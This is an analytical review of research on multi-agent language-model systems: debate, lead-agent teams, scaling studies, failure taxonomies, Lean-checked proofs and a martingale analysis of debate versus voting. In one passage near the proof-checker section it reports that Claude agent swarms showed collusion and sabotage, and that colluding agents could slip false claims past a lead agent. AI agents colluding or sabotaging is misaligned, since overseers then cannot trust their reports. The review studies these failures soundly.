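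Zhuge and colleagues compared captions for 310 news photographs with the names in the accompanying newspaper articles. The similarity score rose from 11.3 for BLIP2 alone to 20.6 for the group, but their examples show that errors still got through. In one photograph, people had gathered outside the Tucson hospital where Representative Gabrielle Giffords was recovering. BLIP2 placed the scene in San Francisco, and the group repeated this error and added that the crowd was mourning the victims of a shooting at the hospital. For an eruption in Iceland, BLIP2 wrote "a volcano is a volcano that is a volcano", and the group placed the eruption in Hawaii.

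In both cases the longer caption looked more informative but was less accurate. The organizer had no access to the picture, so it could not check the vision models' answers. Its questions could produce more detail, but if all three vision models were wrong or guessing, nothing in the procedure would reveal it.

The picture tasks did need separate models, because text-davinci-003 could not process images. That reason no longer applies when a single model can handle both pictures and text, as GPT-4 and its successors can.

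### Several voices in one model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. Kim and colleagues studied the reasoning of two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in maths, science, logic and following instructions. They compared these with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which come from the same base models but did not have this training.

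A third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each chain of thought and counted four "conversational behaviours": asking a question and then answering it, shifting to another perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. Kim and colleagues adjusted for text length, since longer texts have room for more of these behaviours. After this adjustment, DeepSeek-R1 was still 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer questions repeatedly, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective repeatedly. The differences between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were even larger, including 29 points for conflict. Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with those of a human rater and GPT-5.2.

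Gemini also had to count the distinct perspectives, fill in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each one, describe its expertise and mark which parts of the text belonged to it. In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." Gemini found seven perspectives in its reasoning. One kept proposing new wordings, and another objected when a proposal added an idea that wasn't in the original sentence. Gemini found only one perspective in DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about the same sentence.

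To check this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86), and it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. So Gemini can tell different people apart. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test can't show how often Gemini would mistake one person thinking aloud for several people. For example, it might count a second speaker when someone doing a calculation writes "Wait, that can't be right" and changes their mind.

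### Making a model more conversational

The comparison between models cannot show that conversation improves reasoning, because the same training might produce both. Kim and colleagues therefore changed a model's behaviour directly. They used a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They broke its internal activity into "features" with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. One feature is usually active on words that express surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and 66% of the passages in which it was active were conversations.

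Kim and colleagues strengthened this feature while the model solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more frequent. When they pushed the feature in the opposite direction, the behaviours became rarer and accuracy fell to 23.8%.

This is good evidence that the feature affects how well the model solves these puzzles, but weaker evidence that the conversation is responsible, because the model may also have kept trying for longer. In the published example, it had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the intervention, it wrote a short paragraph, used numbers it had not been given and answered wrongly. With the intervention, it made many attempts until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). Persistence helps in Countdown, since each attempt is another chance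 and is easy to check. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they counted the behaviours, but not when they reported accuracy. A test in which both versions of the model wrote equally long solutions would separate the two explanations.

They did test whether strengthening any feature would have the same effect. Randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than non-conversational ones. This supports their view, but the difference is small next to the 27.7 points gained with the chosen feature. The conversational features also had to be active near the beginning of a sentence, while the others did not. Strengthening a feature at the start of a sentence might help by making the model begin something new, whether or not it sounds like conversation.

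The opposite intervention made all four behaviours rarer, including conflict between perspectives, but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. That small drop is also hard to reconcile with a large role for conversation.

Two of the researchers later described the result more strongly. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) says that the conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks". That claim is about DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but Kim and colleagues ran their interventions on much smaller models, mostly on Countdown. For the two large models, they have only a statistical analysis of the text the models wrote, which attributes a little over 20% of the accuracy advantage to social behaviours.

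### Training only for correct answers

Kim and colleagues also asked whether conversation would appear if nobody rewarded it. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown. Nine tenths of the reward depended on a correct answer and one tenth on the right format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. The model asked and answered more questions, and conflicts between perspectives became more frequent. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased.

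So the training did favour something that Gemini labelled as conversation. In one solution from step 120, the model had to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. It began with four sums, each followed by a remark that the result was not 14. Gemini counted four questions with answers, four shifts of perspective and four conflicts in this passage. It also counted four "verifications", which Kim and colleagues treat as a separate behaviour that conversation is supposed to encourage. At least here, trying a sum and rejecting it counted as both conversation and checking, so it is not surprising that the two increased together during training.

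Gemini divided this solution between two personas, one to try sums and one to assess progress. The first persona tried eight sums, but three of them were the same sum in a different order, and so were another three. It wrote 56 + 66 as 112 in one attempt and 122 in another, and it worked out the same total as 164 and later as 163. The second persona pointed out neither the repetition nor the inconsistent arithmetic. It remarked that "we need to rethink our approach", but all eight attempts used only addition and subtraction. It finally suggested that the puzzle might be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14 is a solution.

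This is one solution by a small, half-trained model, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is much better. But Kim and colleagues don't report, for any model, how often an internal disagreement followed a real error or led to a correction. They counted behaviours in the text and compared the counts with final-answer accuracy. Without labels for the wrong reasoning steps, these counts can't measure how well the models detected errors.

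### Dialogues against monologues

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues trained small models to imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning. One group learned from dialogues in which two to four personas solved Countdown puzzles together, and another learned from ordinary monologues solving the same puzzles. All the examples ended with correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 38% of the puzzles if it had started with dialogues and 28% if it had started with monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

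This is the most direct comparison between dialogue and monologue, and the difference for Llama is large. But the examples differed in more than the number of speakers. In the published dialogue, one persona reaches 20, another points out that the target is 32, and they try again. The published monologue about the same puzzle goes straight to the solution and checks it once. A model that imitates the dialogues therefore learns to recover from a failed attempt, which the monologue doesn't show. The comparison lacks a control monologue in which one person makes the same false starts and corrects them.

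Starting with dialogues also helped the models later learn a different task, telling true political claims from false ones. On this task, Kim and colleagues compared them only with models that had not learned from any examples beforehand, so monologues might have helped as much.

The experiments support the claim that models reason better when they try alternatives, reject failures and start again, which is narrower than the claim about a society. Text that records this process often sounds like people talking. None of the interventions changed the voices' personalities or expertise while keeping the number of attempts and corrections the same, so whether those differences matter remains untested.

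### One model or several

Even if the voices are real in some useful sense, they aren't independent. They come from the same model, and each continues from everything the earlier voices wrote. If the model misreads the problem in the first line, every later voice starts from that misreading. A single chain of thought also ends in one answer, so there is nothing to vote on. Separate agents don't share a text, at least until they read each other's answers.

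However, a reasoning model may already do much of what debate added in 2023. If one agent proposes, questions and revises by itself, a second agent that does the same has less to contribute. Kim and colleagues did not compare a single reasoning model with a group of debating agents, whether or not both wrote the same total amount of reasoning. Evans and colleagues still see a use for groups, because current reasoning models produce only one line of discussion and they want to build systems with several in parallel.

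## Teams with a lead agent and sub-agents

In a team with a lead agent, several agents work on different parts of a task at once, whereas a single reasoning model follows one line of thought at a time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a team, which runs the Research feature of Claude, the company's AI model. Unlike the vision models in the mindstorms, Anthropic's sub-agents have the same general abilities as their lead, and the system uses several because the work is too much for one.

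### One question from start to finish

In one example, Anthropic describes asking agents to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team found the answer, but a single agent, searching slowly one step at a time, did not.

The lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off the conversation if it exceeds 200,000 tokens. Then it divides up the work, perhaps by giving each sub-agent a group of companies, and writes a brief for each one. A good brief states the objective, the format of the answer, which tools and sources to use and where the sub-agent's task ends. The lead usually sends out three to five sub-agents at a time. Each one searches, assesses the results, chooses its next search and finally sends back a summary of its findings. The lead combines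 these summaries and can send out more sub-agents if something is missing. At the end, a separate citation agent searches the documents for passages that support the claims in the report.

Errors can start in the lead agent's brief to its sub-agents. Anthropic's first lead agents wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a sub-agent researched the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The sub-agents could not detect the overlap because they had no contact with each other. The lead could detect it only afterwards, since it waits for each set of sub-agents to finish and cannot redirect them while they work. Anthropic then prompted the lead to write more detailed briefs. It also added rules about team size, because early versions sometimes used 50 sub-agents for a simple question.

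A false finding is harder to catch than a bad brief. Suppose a sub-agent reads an old web page and reports a director who has since left the board. The lead sees the sub-agent's report but not everything the sub-agent read, so a plausible name gives the lead no reason for doubt. The lead could send a second sub-agent to check the same company, but the briefs are meant to prevent duplicated work. An efficient division of labour produces only one answer to each question, so there aren't enough answers for a majority vote. The citation agent has the documents, but its job is to find a source for the claim, so it can cite the old page.

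People who tested early versions of Anthropic's agents noticed that they consistently chose content farms (websites that mass-produce text to rank high in search results) over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. All the agents had this bias, so a larger team would not have exposed it. Anthropic then added advice about source quality to the prompts.

### The gain and its price

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40%, for example, would rise to about 76%. Both models date from 2025 and are far weaker than current ones.

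The team probably also used much more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens".

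That is an advantage if one agent cannot usefully spend so many tokens by itself. But it doesn't show that a team uses tokens more effectively than one agent, which only a comparison at equal token budgets can test.

### Five arrangements on one budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, attempted that comparison. One of them is Yilun Du, who led the 2023 debate experiment. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team:

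- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- Decentralized agents debate as peers and try to reach a consensus.
- A centralized team has a lead agent that assigns the work, checks the results and combines them.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent and also lets the sub-agents exchange some messages directly.

Unlike the samples in self-consistency, the independent agents don't vote, so their results don't measure how well a majority vote would have done.

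The researchers tested these arrangements on six tasks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a total of 260 combinations. All the tasks require an agent to use tools over several steps. Each system had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so each member of a team had fewer.

| Average success in % | One agent | Lead agent with sub-agents | Independent agents |
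| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (work of a junior analyst) | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8 | about 32 | about 21 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | about 56 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 17.0 |

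Compared with a single agent, a team with a lead agent nearly doubled the success rate on the finance task but halved it on the Minecraft task. Debate did almost as well as the lead-agent team on finance (60.9% success) and slightly better than a single agent on the web task (34.7%) and the office task (66.4%). Across all six tasks and all four kinds of team, the average relative change in success rate was −0.3%.

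The records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A lead agent split this task among three sub-agents. One researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and the third crafted the wall. In the finance task, the sub-agents could work separately on regulatory news, company filings and the effects on operations. A single agent had to go through these one by one and ran out of steps before covering enough.

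The web task is the closest to what Anthropic's research system does, and the lead agent brought almost no gain on it. This fits Anthropic's explanation that its own team did well mainly by using more tokens. However, the budget of 4,800 tokens is tiny compared with the 200,000 that one of Anthropic's agents can hold in its context. A team should help most when a task is too large for one agent, which can't be tested with such a small budget.

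It's also unclear whether the budgets were equal. By the paper's measure of success per 1,000 tokens, the lead-agent teams were 3.1 times less efficient than a single agent. Since the average success rates in that comparison were almost identical (46.3% and 46.6%), the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The 4,800-token budget may cover only reasoning, not messages between agents. If so, the teams' losses are worse than they look, and their gain on finance came partly from extra computation.

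The two programming tasks used only 20 problems for each combination of model and arrangement, so the result for a single combination has a margin of error of about 20 points. The averages over eight models are more reliable.

### The 45% threshold

Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They derive this from a regression that predicts success from such things as the capability of the model, the number of tools and the number of agents. With each variable measured in standard deviations from its average, the effect of adding agents is

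0.040 − 0.236 × *P*,

where *P* is the success rate of a single agent on the task. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

The calculated threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

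The researchers call this effect their most robust finding, but the −0.236 coefficient, which describes how the benefit of extra agents shrinks, did not pass either of their stricter statistical checks at the usual 5% level. The coefficient that passed both describes a different pattern, in which the other arrangements tend to do well on tasks where one agent does well. The threshold fit 94% of the 16 combinations of model and task on the two programming benchmarks. But on Terminal-Bench, a single agent averaged only 34.4%, and adding a lead agent still made results worse.

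The 45% threshold is best treated as a rough warning. Whether agents can do the parts of a task separately seems at least as important. SWE-bench and PlanCraft are both above the threshold, but the lead-agent team lost less than two points on SWE-bench and more than 28 on PlanCraft.

### How much errors multiply

Kim, Gu and colleagues report how much errors grow in each arrangement, with a single agent set at 1. The factor is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating peers, 5.1 for the hybrid team and 4.4 for the team with a lead agent. They attribute the difference to the lead checking the sub-agents' work before combining it, while independent agents pass their mistakes straight into the result.

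A factor of 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so that would be impossible. The factor is an estimate of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the records of the runs. The study has a second measure that simply divides a team's failure rate by that of a single agent, and its values are only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates give a similar picture:

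- Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, and 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18.
- Teams with a lead agent failed 53.7% of the time, and 53.7 / 53.4 = 1.01.

Teams with a lead agent did clearly better than teams with no coordination, but on average they did only as well as one agent working alone.

Even as a measure of wasted work, the factor of 17.2 for independent agents is puzzling, because these agents exchange no messages and the researchers counted no coordination failures among them. The factor also has no significant effect of its own on success in the regression (p = 0.66). Each arrangement has a single value of the factor for all tasks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of error growth from that of other differences between arrangements.

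A lead agent reduced some kinds of mistakes more than others. With one, agents overlooked something established earlier at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8–25.2% at baseline. The rate of logical contradictions was 9.1%, compared with 12.3–18.7%. Numerical errors fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%, and debate reduced them by the same amount. In the hybrid team, they rose to 26.4%. That team also had the highest rate of coordination failures, in which agents misunderstood or interfered with each other, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in the team with a lead agent and no direct contact between sub-agents.

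These figures suggest that a lead agent is better at detecting gaps and contradictions than at detecting wrong numbers. They don't prove that it detected anything, because nobody labelled the errors that reached the lead and counted how many it stopped. The figures could also reflect sub-agents making fewer mistakes because their tasks were narrower.

Another result casts doubt on how much the lead matters as a checker. On the web task, Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company. For all three companies, teams with a weak lead and strong sub-agents did better than teams with a strong lead and weak sub-agents. With Claude models, a weak lead and strong sub-agents scored 42%, while a team using only the strong model scored 32%. Anthropic's own system, however, uses its stronger model as the lead.

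### Missing checks and bad checks

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems built on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. Their taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and problems with verification.

Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2% of the failures, and incorrect verification for 9.1%. Runs that ended too early, which belong to the same group, accounted for another 6.2%, bringing the group's total to 23.5%. Incorrect checks were slightly more common than missing or incomplete ones, so adding a verifier is only part of the solution. Still, when Cemri and colleagues added a verification step to one system, success rose by 15.6%. A verification step can also catch failures from the other two groups, such as a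 sub-agent misunderstanding its task.

Later studies have used the same taxonomy on newer systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that can consult a stronger model. In over 1,600 failed runs, the most common problems were incorrect verification and agents ignoring what another agent had told them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) has a category called "detection without consequence". In failures like these, an agent may have the right information, but it doesn't change the result.

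Misunderstandings between agents also become more likely as the team hands off work more often. Using the records from Cemri and colleagues, *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates that a handoff stays on target about 93% to 98% of the time. If each handoff goes wrong independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *h* handoffs goes wrong is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*h*. With *q* = 5%, that is 23% for five handoffs and 64% for twenty. Such a misalignment occurred in 62.1% of the 330 runs of ChatDev, one of the systems, in which agents play roles in a software company. The formula leaves out any chance of repair, which a good lead agent should provide.

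Finding the errors afterwards is difficult even with the full record. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the records of multi-agent runs step by step for hidden errors. Gemini flagged 383 in 165 runs of Magentic-One, a system with a lead agent, 52 of which had succeeded. Two people then checked a sample of 45 runs from several systems. They found 21 errors that Gemini had missed, spread over 11 runs, but both people had independently found only five of the 21. Many of the missed or disputed cases depended on evidence from distant parts of the record. A lead agent that reads only its sub-agents' summaries is less able to spot such cases than Gemini, which had the full record.

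### Teams with a proof checker

The largest successful teams of 2026 wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step and rejects any that doesn't follow. They therefore did not have to rely on agents to check each other.

In September, Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof's roughly 13 million lines in about eleven days, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the result two months later with a newer model, general-purpose tools and a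 shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalizing the proof took 30 hours.

Other teams stop benefiting from more agents at sizes far below 1,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and their formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams that build web applications, tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

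Proofs are easier to divide among agents because an agent can use another's result without discussing it. The September team used Prove2Me (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a platform where agents contribute formal proofs to a common project and reuse what others have proved. Lean has already checked these proofs, so agents don't have to read the reasoning or judge whether to trust it.

The checker also keeps errors from accumulating. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without a checker, the chance that the whole proof is valid is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If a checker rejects every invalid step and the agents try again, they need about 1,010 attempts at individual steps, on average, to produce a valid proof. Agents that are right only 10% of the time would need about 10,000. The checker rejects an invalid step even if every agent agrees on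 it.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a project in which agents helped expose errors made by people. The theorem classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof covers about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, staff at the company Axiom directed dozens of agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the problems they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were more serious departures that they had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that they found an issue in a published argument for this theorem and used a different one.

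Lean catches every invalid step that the final proof depends on. People still have to confirm that the definitions and the theorem mean what mathematicians intend, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, but this requires reading far less than 43 million lines.

Most work for a lead agent has no such checker, so the result depends on how the agents treat each other. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), Anthropic reported coordination failures, collusion and even sabotage in experiments with swarms of Claude agents. Colluding agents might well get a false claim past a lead agent that reads only their summaries, whereas Lean would reject an invalid step.

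According to Anthropic, agents work together more efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, than when they are long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy. This favours a lead agent that writes clear briefs for its sub-agents. However, a clear brief doesn't ensure that the lead can check the result. It can often check a proof by reading it, but if it asks for the names of a company's directors, it has to accept the answer or send another agent to look again.

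## Debate compared with a vote: the 2025 experiment and its proof

A vote takes less computation than any other way of combining several agents' answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that debate adds little to a vote, and gave a mathematical explanation for this. Most of their results come from two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are far weaker than current ones.

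### The same group before and after debate

Five copies of one model first answer a question separately, and the baseline is a majority vote over these five answers. The copies then debate, and Choi and colleagues take a new majority vote after two, three and five rounds. They count the first answers as round 0, so each copy revises its answer twice in a two-round debate.

The seven tests were 100 arithmetic expressions, 300 GSM8K problems, 272 questions on medicine and 126 on formal logic from MMLU, and 300 questions each from HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, CommonsenseQA tests common sense, and HH-RLHF tests whether a model can pick which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

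| Average accuracy in % | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate in which agents see only their neighbours, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

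The vote had the best average for both models, though it used five answers and a two-round debate used fifteen. Longer debates between peers did worse than shorter ones, and after five rounds the Qwen group was less accurate than a single agent. Adding agents helped more than adding rounds. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that accuracy on MATH rose from 53.4% with two agents to 56.6% with six, while adding rounds did not steadily improve it.

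Stronger models gave closer results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and a two-round debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and a one-round debate differed by at most one percentage point on each of four tests. Debate beat the vote when Choi and colleagues told the Qwen2.5-7B agents to act as doctors, psychologists and other professionals on the medical questions, but only by five questions (84.2% to 82.4%).

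### Where the vote's lead comes from

With Qwen, the vote led overall only because of the two maths tests. It scored 99% on arithmetic, against 76% for a two-round debate, and 94.0% on GSM8K, against 88.7%. On the other five tests, which were multiple-choice, debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote was still ahead on those five, by 66.1% to 64.7%. After two rounds, the two methods were therefore about equal on multiple-choice questions, and voting's advantage was mainly in calculations.

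Arithmetic suits voting unusually well, because wrong sums scatter over many numbers and two matching right answers are often enough to win.

The reason debate did so badly is less obvious. After the first exchange, the average Qwen agent answered only 54.0% of the arithmetic questions correctly, compared with 81.4% for an agent working alone. Perhaps the agents replaced correct answers with wrong ones after reading each other's replies. But they also had to end each reply with the answer in curly brackets and could write at most 512 tokens. A reply that reached the limit before giving an answer, or left out the brackets, would presumably have been marked wrong even if the sum was right. Choi and colleagues don't report how many revised replies lacked a readable answer.

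They did show how much this can matter. On GSM8K with Qwen, they scored the same methods once with their own answer format and once with the method that Du and colleagues had used to pick answers out of the text:

| Accuracy on GSM8K in % | Own answer format | Du and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 87.1 | 66.2 |
| Vote | 94.0 | 67.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 88.7 | 75.3 |

Debate beats the vote by 8 points with the older scoring method but loses by 5 with the newer one. A scoring program that misses many correct answers may find more of them after a debate, perhaps because agents copy each other's layout. This doesn't prove that the 2023 result was an artefact, because Du and colleagues used a different model. But their lead over the vote was only 17 problems out of 300, or about 6 points, while changing the scoring method here shifted the result by 13 points.

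### Belief as a set of counts

Choi and colleagues' proof treats an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one assigns the right answer a probability of 3/5. The counts, which need not be whole numbers, represent the model's inclinations before it sees the other agents' replies.

To answer, the agent draws a random set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution centred on its belief, then draws an answer according to those probabilities. The two steps imitate a model's uncertainty and its random sampling of words. Averaged over both steps, the agent in the example gives the right answer 60% of the time.

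In a debate round, the agent sees *N* answers, including its own latest one, and adds 1 to the count of an answer each time it appears. Let *S* be the agent's total count and *p* its belief in the right answer, so that the right answer has a count of *pS*. If every agent has the same belief *p*, then on average *pN* of the *N* answers are right. The expected new belief is

(*pS* + *pN*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*.

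The expected value of the belief therefore stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because it goes up and down, but the expected amount after the next bet is always the current amount.

With counts of 3 and 2 and five answers to read, the agent expects 3 right answers and 2 wrong ones. That would bring its counts to 6 and 4, which is still 60%. The actual answers vary, and so does the new belief:

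| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is again 60%. The agents move towards the truth in some debates and away from it in others, and the two effects cancel.

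### What this means for the group's answer

The theorem is about the average agent, but the experiment measures the accuracy of a vote, and the two can change differently. In the example, a vote over the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. In the first round of debate, every agent adds the same five answers to the same starting counts, so they all end up with the same new belief, whether it is 80% or 30%. A vote over their next answers is right 66.7% of the time, and after another round 66.2%.

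After debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the agents are more often wrong together, so a vote corrects fewer of their mistakes. *Who Convinced Whom?* also found more unanimous wrong answers in real debates than among agents that revised alone. In this model, debate followed by a vote is therefore slightly worse than a vote alone, which matches the experiment's average result.

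Choi and colleagues also prove that a large enough group will probably vote for the right answer if it is the model's most probable one. This guarantee applies only when the number of agents exceeds *K*/Δ², where *K* is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong one. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, the guarantee requires more than 100 agents. It is of no practical use for a group of five, where Condorcet's arithmetic explains the gain better.

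### Does an agent only count?

The proof's biggest simplification is that an agent's update depends on the other agents' answers but not their reasoning, so a good argument and a bad one have the same effect if they end in the same answer. If this were accurate, hiding the reasoning would make no difference, but in the 2023 experiment doing so lowered debate's score by several points.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly on two newer small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. They took a correct and an incorrect argument about the same question from saved debates in which some agents had been right and others wrong. They removed every mention of an answer, made the arguments equally long, and measured how probable the right answer became after an agent read one or the other. The correct argument was more persuasive for both models on both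 tests. For the model and test with the smallest effect, the odds on the right answer were about seven times as high after the correct argument as after the incorrect one (geometric average).

The number of messages supporting an answer also had a large effect. When an agent read three short messages that did little more than support the right answer, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5%. Messages that omitted the answer changed accuracy very little. So these agents respond to both the number of supporters and the quality of the reasoning, but the proof covers only the number.

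Zhao and colleagues extend the proof by letting the agent add counts for the answers its own checking supports. Its belief in the right answer then rises only if that answer's share of the added counts exceeds the current belief. Suppose an agent has 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, and its checking adds 2 more. If 1.5 of those go to the right answer, the belief rises from 60% to 7.5/12 = 62.5%. If they are split evenly, it falls to 7/12 = 58.3%. So an agent that checks no better than a coin toss does harm when the group is already more right than wrong. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) arrives at the same condition for what it calls a "private critique" and trains models to meet it.

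Some models seem to meet this condition without special training. In Zhao and colleagues' ordinary debates, Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over a vote on the first answers, as the martingale predicts, while Qwen3-4B stayed ahead of the vote in later rounds. Qwen3-4B is newer and may be better at judging arguments. But the averages for Qwen2.5-3B cover four tests and those for Qwen3-4B cover only two of them, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

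### Do all agents start with the same belief?

The cancellation in the formula also requires that each agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read each other, and for an agent that reads only its own answers. The proof therefore implies that rereading its own answers, like debate, neither helps nor hurts an agent on average.

An agent's expected belief can change between rounds when agents see only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, each starting with a count of 1 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, where only the agent at one end answers correctly. That agent reads its own answer and the middle agent's, and its belief in the right answer stays at 1/2. The middle agent reads all three answers and drops to 2/5, or 40%. The agent at the far end sees no right answer and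 drops to 1/4. The three beliefs average about 38%, which is below the middle agent's 40%, so the middle agent's belief is expected to fall slightly in the next round.

This breaks the martingale for a single agent but does not tend to move the group towards the truth. Agents with unequal beliefs move towards their neighbours' beliefs, whether or not those are right. The same applies to teams of different models. If all agents read each other's answers and have equal total counts, individual beliefs may drift, but the group's combined belief is expected to stay the same.

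Choi and colleagues checked the limited-contact debates on the formal logic questions by running the next round five times from the same state. Average accuracy changed by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points for Qwen and by about a point or less for Llama, so the martingale was a good approximation over a single round.

### Are the measured beliefs flat?

As further evidence, Choi and colleagues plot the five agents' average accuracy over five debate rounds and describe the lines as essentially flat, which is true of most of them. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 80.2% and 80.3% on the medical questions and fell from 79.0% to 78.7% on HellaSwag.

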